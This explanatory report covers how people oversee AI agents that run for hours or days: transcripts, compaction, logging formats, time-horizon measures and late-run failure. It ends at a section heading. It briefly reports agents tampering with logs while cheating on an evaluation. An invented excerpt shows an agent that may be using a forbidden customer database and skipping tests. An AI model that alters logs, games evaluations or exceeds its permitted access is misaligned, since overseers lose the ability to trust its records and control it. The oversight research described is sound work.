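# Monitoring AI agents that run for hours or days

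## What is a long-running agent, and what does overseeing it involve?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. The loop continues until the agent stops or someone stops it. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to finish. A long-running agent is one whose runs last hours or days without continuous human attention.

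Agent runs that last hours or days are recent. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that many of the most sophisticated agents of 2025 worked in a single conversational thread. It adds that by February 2026, systems of several agents operated on their own for hours. Five months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks".

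Overseeing an agent means being able to find out what it is doing or has done, judge whether that matches the request, and stop or reverse it if it does not. This takes little effort with a chatbot, because the person reads each answer before acting on it. An agent acts between human checks, and in a long run it can do a great deal before the next one.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the agent loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose an engineer asks an agent at six in the evening to move a codebase of 400 files to the new version of a programming framework, keep every test passing, and leave the customer database alone. She then goes home.

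The program around the model first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the engineer's request. It converts this text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then writes either a message to the engineer or a tool call, which specifies one action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web request. Here, it writes a tool call to list the files. The program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which then writes a tool call to open the first file. This loop continues until the model writes a message without a tool call. That message may be a report that the job is done or a question.

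Each request carries the history so far, so the prompt keeps growing, but every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take into account at once. Suppose each tool call and its result add 2,000 tokens and the window holds 200,000. The agent would fill the window after 100 calls, with most of the files still to do. Codex handles this by compaction. When the context passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the earlier part with a shorter summary and continues the run. If each summary takes 10,000 tokens, a night of 1,000 calls needs about ten compactions. An early version of Codex wrote the summary as ordinary text. The version Bolin describes uses an item with encrypted content, so the engineer could not read it to check whether the line about the customer database was still there.

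To save time, the agent may also start and direct other agents, called subagents, and give each one a folder to convert. Each subagent has its own loop and context window. The stored record of a run, called its transcript, contains the instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and their results. Even a complete transcript may not be fully readable. Codex, for example, receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted version.

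### Running time, volume and difficulty

People call a run "long" because it took many hours, contained many actions, or involved a hard task. These properties occur separately more often than one might expect.

Elapsed running time is the wall-clock time an agent spends working. Anthropic measured it in Claude Code, its coding agent, from when the agent starts work to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The data cover only interactive sessions and end in early 2026, so they are a poor guide to jobs that people leave running overnight.

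An agent that runs for weeks, on the other hand, can spend most of that time waiting. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery, working only in short bursts between waits. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, which documents a platform where agents persist for days, weeks or months, gives the example of an agent that is dormant 99% of the time. The parts order could easily leave a shorter transcript than the overnight migration, even though it takes weeks.

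How much there is to check depends on the number of actions or tokens. Subagents can increase that number without making the run longer, since eight of them working for one hour may produce as much as one agent working for eight. OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents in agent workdays, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours* defines as standard eight-hour shifts. By October 2026, each researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026). That is about 46 hours of agent work per day, which is possible only if agents run in parallel.

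A figure for "tokens used" may be fifty times the length of anything a person would have to read, because the loop sends the history again with each request. In the illustration, the history grows to 200,000 tokens, but the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million. Bolin acknowledges that the data sent grows quadratically; caching saves most of the repeated computation.

Then there is the time horizon, the best-known number in this area and probably the most misread. It comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to attempt them, and takes the geometric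 mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)).

The 50% horizon is the value of t at which a = b log t. The formula does not include how long the agent ran. METR states that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so at, say, four times human speed, an agent would finish a twelve-hour task in three hours. An agent can also run for longer than the length METR assigns to its task. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If the 400 files in the migration are nearly independent of one another, the agent could work all night on what METR would count as a short task.

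Horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 50% estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), published in January, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The same calculation on METR's previous set of tasks had given 109 days, so the estimated pace depends noticeably on which tasks are used.

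The recent values are also very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and few were left that could show its upper limit. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models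 did worse on work that required judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

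Agents seem to succeed less often on a company's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with METR-style horizons that he derives from the models' scores on a general capability index. At 80% success, the derived horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap must come from the tasks, because METR's are self-contained and a program can grade most of them, while a researcher's daily work is less tidy and isn't a fixed set of tasks. The lower numbers matter more for oversight, because if an agent finishes about a third of its four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, somebody has to notice and deal with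 the rest.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can step in before an action, during the run or after the run. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action beforehand. This can prevent a bad command from doing any damage, but someone must be present every time and able to see what the command will do. In the migration, approving 1,000 tool calls at 15 seconds each takes just over four hours, and the agent is idle while the engineer sleeps. Cloudflare's documentation allows for human approvals that take hours to days.

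Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeded 40% by 750 sessions. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence anyway. OpenAI also reported from its own use that, in long runs, checking single actions is no longer enough to track where the whole sequence is heading.

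Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary takes fewer clicks than approving each step, but more attention. The person needs a live view they can keep up with and a way to halt the agent. Newer Claude Code users interrupt 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupt around 9% (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic interprets the increase as active monitoring by people who have stopped approving every step. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many problems users missed. The rate may also rise because users who no longer approve actions in advance have fewer other ways to correct the agent.

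The evidence also comes from short stretches of work. It is easy to watch an agent for 45 seconds, but nobody watches one for nine hours, and Infobae reports that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. An agent can make oversight easier by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. If the agent has a question at two in the morning, the migration waits until the engineer wakes, unless she has told the agent to carry on without asking.

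Reviewing a run afterwards lets people work on their own schedule, and for an overnight run it is often the only option. It requires a readable record, time to read it, and the ability to undo what turns out to be wrong. File edits are usually easy to reverse if the team keeps earlier versions, but sent emails are not. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million sampled tool calls and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. Longer runs are more likely to include at least one such call. If every call independently carried a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 10 calls would include at least one about 8% of the time, and a run of 100 calls about 55% of the time. In practice, irreversible actions cluster in certain kinds of work, so a migration confined to a copy of the code might contain none, while an agent that answers customers' letters might take a great many.

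Reading time is harder to avoid. The migration's 1,000 calls produce about two million tokens, or 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The engineer will probably read the closing message, run the tests and sample the changed files instead. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited, so the closing message alone is weak evidence. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that work by OpenAI's agents can look complete but contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. Mistakes also take more work to correct in a long run. If the agent misread the framework's new rules at 9 p.m., by 7 a.m. it has built ten hours of further work on the mistake.

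## What record does a long run leave, and why is it hard to read?

After running overnight, the migration agent leaves its edited files and a transcript. The files show the state of the code at 7 a.m., and the transcript is the main evidence of how the code got there, including anything the agent tried and then undid.

### What a transcript contains

A transcript contains the instructions, tool calls and results, and typically also metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). It may also include the chain of thought, depending on the model and the setup.

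Very little of the record is the agent explaining itself. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured coding runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from well-known Python projects. The average transcript had 48,400 tokens over 40 steps. Tool results made up 63% of it, the commands and edits inside tool calls 25%, and the initial instructions 9%. Everything the agent wrote in ordinary prose made up about 4%. That share would be higher for a model that records long reasoning, and 40 steps is a short run.

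Much of the tool output is useless. In one run that Xiao and colleagues examined, the agent ran a test suite and got back 1,995 tokens, of which 1,714 listed individual tests, nearly all passing, before the one failure that mattered. Edits add repetition, because the agent quotes the old and new passages in its tool call and the tool then returns the new passage again. *CORVUS* (2026), which proposes a way to shorten coding transcripts, reports that each time an ordinary agent reopens a file, the transcript gains another copy and keeps the older versions. A reviewer may therefore find five versions of one file and have to work out which was current when the agent made a particular decision. *TraceLite* (2026) found that 41.75% of tool outputs in runs by the model GPT-5.6-Luna overlapped with at least one other output in the same run.

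Failed attempts stay in the transcript too, usually with nothing to mark them as abandoned. An agent may edit a file, run the tests, undo the edit and try something similar an hour later, and a reader going in order cannot tell which attempt the agent will keep. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which turns coding transcripts into diagrams, reports that agents on difficult tasks frequently got stuck in loops, repeating code searches or tests without making progress.

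Subagents split the record of a run across several transcripts. The main agent's transcript may contain only the instruction it gave a subagent and the answer it got back, so a reviewer who doubts the answer has to find the subagent's transcript and match it to the main agent's.

The record can also have gaps. If the surrounding program stores only the current context, compaction erases the earlier part of the run. A program that saves every message as it arrives keeps the full record, but the reviewer has to remember that after compaction the agent was working from a summary and could no longer see the earlier messages. Some programs also cut long outputs. Trae Agent, the coding agent whose transcripts Xiao and colleagues read, kept only the first 16 kilobytes of a tool's output, so neither the agent nor a later reader would see an error printed after that. A run that crashes and resumes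 from a saved state can leave repeated steps in the record or lose the last few minutes before the crash. Even investigators with the developer's cooperation may start from a partial record. METR (2026) received a fuller set of transcripts from OpenAI only after noting that earlier ones were incomplete.

### Reading an excerpt

The following lines from the overnight migration are invented for illustration. The engineer had told the agent to convert the code, keep every test passing and leave the customer database alone.

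```
611  reasoning   Session tests still fail at login. Same cause as
                 before, so I'll use the other config again.
612  command     cp config/staging.yml config/test.yml
612  output      (empty)
613  command     run-tests sessions
613  output      [1,862 lines cut] 214 passed, 3 skipped
614  compaction  Summary: sessions folder converted, all tests pass.
                 Next: billing folder.
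615  subagent    Convert the billing folder. Use the same approach
                 as for sessions.
```

In call 612 the agent replaces the test settings with those of the staging system, a rehearsal copy of the live service. The empty output is normal, since the copying command prints nothing when it succeeds. The step is harmless if staging.yml points to a database of made-up records, but if it points to the customer database, 214 tests have just run against data that the agent was supposed to leave alone. To find out, the reviewer needs the contents of that file, which the agent may have opened 400 calls earlier. The reviewer also needs to find the earlier occasion that "again" refers to.

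It is also unclear whether the original code skipped the three tests or the agent disabled them at midnight. After the compaction, the agent's context no longer mentions the skipped tests, and the agent continues from "all tests pass". The subagent then receives an instruction to use the same approach, which may or may not include the borrowed settings. The instruction doesn't mention the customer database.

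Searching a transcript for a word like "error" can miss problems described in other words. Dubois and colleagues had this difficulty when they looked for cases where a model had refused to continue a cybersecurity task. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few refusals, then read other transcripts and found clear refusals that were worded differently.

### How long would it take to read everything?

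A run that leaves a record of 5 million tokens leaves about 3.75 million words to read. At 238 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult reading non-fiction, that would take about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. It would probably take longer, since few people can read code and command output as fast as prose.

Runs of that size are long but not extraordinary. Dubois and colleagues describe an evaluation that allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at a single security challenge. The number of transcripts adds to the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI agents for the government, ran agents built on nine models on 71 such challenges and collected 6,390 transcripts. Many were as long as a novel, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

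Removing repeated and useless text would help. Xiao and colleagues built AgentDiet, a tool that uses a cheaper model to shorten each long step soon after the agent moves past it. It cut the agents' input tokens by 39.9% to 59.7%, and they solved their tasks about as well as before. As an illustration, the table applies that range, and the shares from the study's average transcript, to the run of 5 million tokens, though a run of several days may have a different make-up.

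| What the reviewer reads | Tokens | Hours at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5 million | 263 |
| Everything, after AgentDiet's range of cuts | 2.0–3.0 million | 106–158 |
| The agent's prose and tool calls, without results | 1.4 million | 74 |
| The agent's prose only | 0.19 million | 10 |

Skimming the shortened version at three times normal speed would still take 35 to 53 hours, about a working week for one run. Only the last row, the agent's prose, fits into a day or two, and a reviewer who reads nothing else is relying on the agent's own account of what happened.

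The AgentDiet figures also somewhat overstate the saving, because they count input tokens, so removing one early passage counts again for every later request. More importantly, Xiao and colleagues tested whether the agent could still do its job with the shorter text, not whether a reviewer could still spot a problem. Once an agent has found the faulty file, it no longer needs the other files it opened along the way, but a reviewer checking for unauthorised access would want to see them. Dubois and colleagues give an example from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages had included a file path that revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. A tool that trims routine error messages could easily have removed that path.

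*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. This helps a reviewer who already knows which failure to look for, but one who only wants to know whether anything went wrong can't tell in advance which parts are irrelevant. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full, only the beginning and end of others, and a few turns around any moment of interest. This works well for a large collection of short transcripts, but in a single run of several days, the beginning and end leave out nearly everything.

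### Structured records

A program can also store a run as a series of events with fixed fields. Here are some events from the invented excerpt in that form, with the subagent's first action added:

| Event | Time | Agent | Parent event | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 612 | 02:14:07 | main | 611 | tool call (shell) | success |
| 613 | 02:14:09 | main | 611 | tool call (shell) | success |
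| 614 | 02:21:40 | main | 613 | compaction | 190,000 tokens reduced to 10,000 |
| 615 | 02:21:52 | main | 614 | subagent started | agent B |
| 616 | 02:21:58 | B | 615 | tool call (file read) | success |

Now a reviewer can list every compaction, trace agent B back to the instruction that started it, or pull out everything that happened between two and three in the morning. Timestamps let the reviewer compare the run with other records, such as a database's list of connections. Stable identifiers matter because two agents that number their own calls can each have a "call 612".

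*EffGen* (2026), a framework for running small language models as agents, shows what typed events can hold. When a subagent starts, the event records its specialisation, tools and prompt template. When it finishes, the event records the result, the tokens it used and the tools it called. However, an event is linked to its parent only if the code that triggers it passes on the parent's identifier. If a developer forgets to pass it on, the record is a list of events in time order with no indication of which agent caused what.

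*AgentTrace* (2026) describes logging as a mapping, L(S, E, C) → R, where S is the part of the system an event comes from (the model's reasoning, its operations or its surroundings), E is the event's content, C is metadata, and R is the resulting record. The record should follow a fixed schema, preserve the order of events, be readable by other tools, and accurately reflect the agent's internal and external behaviour. Internal behaviour is the hardest to record accurately, because logging software can capture only the reasoning that a model writes down.

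Fixed fields are not enough to show what happened in the migration either. The table lists event 612 as a successful shell command but omits the name of the file it copied. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats identifiers, timestamps and status as insufficient without the inputs and results of each operation. It also distinguishes records that link many events to one run from records that capture each call to a model or tool. A reviewer of the migration would need both kinds, with the full text attached.

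### What OpenTelemetry standardises

Different products store runs in different formats. *Inspect Scout*, Meridian Labs' transcript search tool, can import from seven named sources and lets developers add others. A common format would spare them that work. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, already provides one for ordinary software. Its basic unit is the span, which records when one operation started and ended and which operation triggered it. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that tracing had standard spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent.

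OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines shared names for operations such as creating or invoking an agent and executing a tool. It also defines fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation it belongs to, the model requested and the model that answered, the tokens used, the reason the model stopped writing, and the type of any error. With these, a company could add up costs or trace failures across agents from several suppliers.

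The conventions make some of the information needed for oversight optional. When a program records an agent's invocation, the only fields it must always fill in are the operation name and the provider, plus the error type if something fails. It must include the agent's and conversation's identifiers only where they apply or are available. The system instructions, the messages sent to the model, the messages it wrote and the definitions of its tools are all "opt-in". OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data, and allows users to filter or truncate them. A system could therefore follow the conventions perfectly and keep no record of which settings file the engineer's agent copied.

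The eight operations on that page also don't include a compaction, a restart or a person's approval. This version of the conventions is no longer the working one. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

### The cost of keeping everything

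The text of a run of 5 million tokens takes up only about 20 megabytes, at about four characters a token. But a program that saves every request to the model in full also saves the history again each time. In the earlier illustration, that multiplied the text by fifty, which would turn 20 megabytes into a gigabyte. Stored files do seem to grow well beyond the text of the run. The 3,973 coding transcripts behind *Graphectory Viewer* averaged about 3 million characters, roughly fifteen times the average that Xiao and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. The two collections come from different agents and models, so the file format may explain only part of the difference.

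In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. They give no figure for storage, and processing is probably the larger expense, since a person or a model has to review what the bank keeps.

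A complete record would also put the privacy of the bank's clients at risk, because it would contain copies of their identity documents and credit histories in a log that engineers and outside suppliers may be able to open. Removing personal data before storage reduces this risk, but it can also remove the evidence that an agent looked at the wrong client's file.

Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that the record is split among several organisations that do not share their data. The bank might have the tool calls, the model's developer the unencrypted reasoning, and the credit agency its own list of queries, so none of them could reconstruct the run alone.

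Srikumar and Nguyen recommend keeping detailed logs where the stakes are high and lighter ones elsewhere, in a shared format with built-in privacy rules. They cite the practice in network security of recording one packet in every thousand. Sampling works for problems that recur, but a log that keeps one tool call in a thousand has a 99.9% chance of missing a single irreversible action. For long runs, it might be better to keep every action and its result, and save space by dropping duplicate copies of the history.

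### What the EU AI Act requires

Some operators will be legally required to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify when the system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, and they must support monitoring both by the provider after sale and by the organisation that uses the system.

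The article sets no format and does not mention chains of thought, tool calls or subagents. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide which events are relevant. An agent that converts a company's code would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

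The duties do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU product laws listed in Annex I already cover, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to Agent Liability EU, an unofficial guide, organisations using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months.

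### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run shell commands can usually change or delete files on the machine where it works. If those files include its transcript, the record is only as reliable as the agent. The agent might damage the record by accident, for example by clearing out a folder of old logs to free disk space, or it might do so deliberately. Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 tried to tamper with logs while cheating on an evaluation.

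To protect the record, the program around the model should send each event to a separate system as it happens, using credentials that the agent never receives. That system should accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones. If the program logs each tool call before carrying it out, even an action that crashes the machine leaves a trace. The operator can also store with each entry a short fingerprint of the previous entry, so that an entry altered later no longer matches the rest of the chain.

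This protects the record only after the program has written it. The contents could still be false, because an agent that controls its machine may be able to influence what its commands print. Records from systems that the agent only connects to are therefore a useful check. In the migration, the customer database's own log would show whether the test machine connected at 02:14, even if the agent's transcript had been cut, compacted or altered.

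## Why do agents drift or fail late in a run?

Long runs would fail more often than short ones simply because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would complete a run of 1,000 steps, about the length of the overnight migration, only 37% of the time.

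Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to get the number of steps, H, that an agent can complete with success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a run of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the agent's score on a test of short questions, but it lets the agent complete runs ten times as long at the same success rate. This can explain both why long runs fail and why time horizons have grown so quickly.

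Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that long runs can be safer than the formula pⁿ suggests, because agents can correct their mistakes, or riskier, because their accuracy can fall as a run goes on.

### The constant-hazard model

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring a task in human working time, as METR does. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, is called the hazard rate, and here it is constant. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

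S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

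METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, so the 0.32 is easy to check. Ord used the first pair in the table, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The next two pairs come from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the last comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 80% value in that last pair was calculated from a percentage change given in the paper.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard is constant | 80% horizon from METR | Actual ratio |
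|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 26 min | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 52 min | 30 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 52 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |

All four ratios are below 0.32, and Claude Opus 4.6's is less than a third of that. The agents are less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard would imply.

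The size of the gap is uncertain, however. The rows come from different editions of METR's tests, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. Comparing the two horizons within a row is therefore safer than looking for a trend down the table. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation also made the fitted curves too shallow, which lowered the 80% horizons in the first three rows.

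Claude Opus 4.6's figures postdate the correction, but they still depend heavily on the shape of METR's curve. A logistic curve predicts almost perfect success on very short tasks, so a few failures on those tasks flatten the fit. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which gives a ratio above 0.2. METR also found that other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If one curve made both changes in full for Claude Opus 4.6, its ratio would be 0.30, nearly what Ord predicted.

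### Does the risk of failure fall during a run?

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve reduces to Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6, which implies that the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

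With k at 0.6, an agent would do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than under the constant hazard Ord first suggested. It would complete 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, rather than 6%, and 84% of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon, rather than 93%.

Hamilton takes the result to mean that agents get better as a run goes on, by overcoming problems. The data don't show this directly, because METR records whether an agent passed tasks of various lengths but not when each failed run went wrong.

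A falling hazard can also appear when no agent improves. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but across all the tasks the 50% horizon is 2.4 hours and the 80% horizon is 37 minutes, a ratio of 0.26. The measured hazard falls because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the runs that continue are mainly on easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper.

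METR's results suggest that tasks of similar length differ in whether an agent can do them. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally launches six runs per task. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would fail on only one task in 64. Much of what looks like bad luck on long tasks must therefore come from particular tasks that the agent can't do, however often it tries.

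The choice of curve matters most at high reliability, where there is the least data. Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted the data better than METR's logistic curve for seven language models and worse for seven others. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability, is a twentieth of the logistic estimate. Nobody can currently tell from these data how long that horizon is.

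### Recovering from mistakes

The pⁿ formula counts every error as fatal, but coding agents recover from many of their errors by reading the message from a failed test and fixing the code. For example, an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps would make about ten mistakes over 1,000 steps, and without any recovery it would almost never finish. If it repaired 99% of its mistakes, it would finish 90% of the time. If it repaired only 90% of them, it would finish 37% of the time. Noticing and repairing errors can matter as much as avoiding them.

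*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study of time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

The independence assumption fails because later steps can correct earlier errors or build on uncorrected ones. If the migration agent breaks a function and a test catches it, the agent loses only a few minutes. But if it misreads one of the framework's new rules and no test covers that rule, it may repeat the error in 300 files. Those 300 errors have one cause, so their probabilities shouldn't be multiplied as if the errors were independent.

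Extra time also seems to help less as a run goes on. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found that it generally used them productively, but the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. The runs still going after 5 million tokens are probably the hardest ones, so this doesn't prove that the agent worked worse late in a run. METR also saw some models' scores jump near the end of the budget, when the program reminded them to submit their work. Those agents apparently already had a passing solution but kept working on it.

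### Repeating earlier mistakes

Finding out whether accuracy falls during a run requires scoring individual steps. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task so simple that they could give the model the whole plan and all the knowledge it needed. The model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added that to a running total.

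Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total and scored each addition by whether it was correct given the previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was error-free in fewer than half of its attempts. An agent with constant 99% accuracy per turn would still have been error-free in 86% of attempts after 15 turns. The models were therefore making new mistakes at an increasing rate.

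The decline late in a run had two likely causes. The growing context might make the task harder whatever it contained, or the model might be imitating errors in its own earlier answers. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues gave models a fabricated record of earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so length itself reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to predict likely text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

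The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Asking a model to check its own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier history helped.

Training models to reason before answering reduced the effect of earlier mistakes on later answers. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether all their previous answers were wrong or all were right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another is that the program removes earlier reasoning from the context, so the model works out each step afresh.

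This is good evidence that a model can stop copying errors from its context, at least in a task where it can ignore them. An agent on a real project often has to work with its earlier errors. The migration agent's mistakes are in the code as well as the transcript, and it has to open those files for its next piece of work. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning among agents on more realistic tests, including household tasks in a text simulation and shopping on a simulated website. They describe their findings as observations about current models that further training might change.

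### Losing track of the current state

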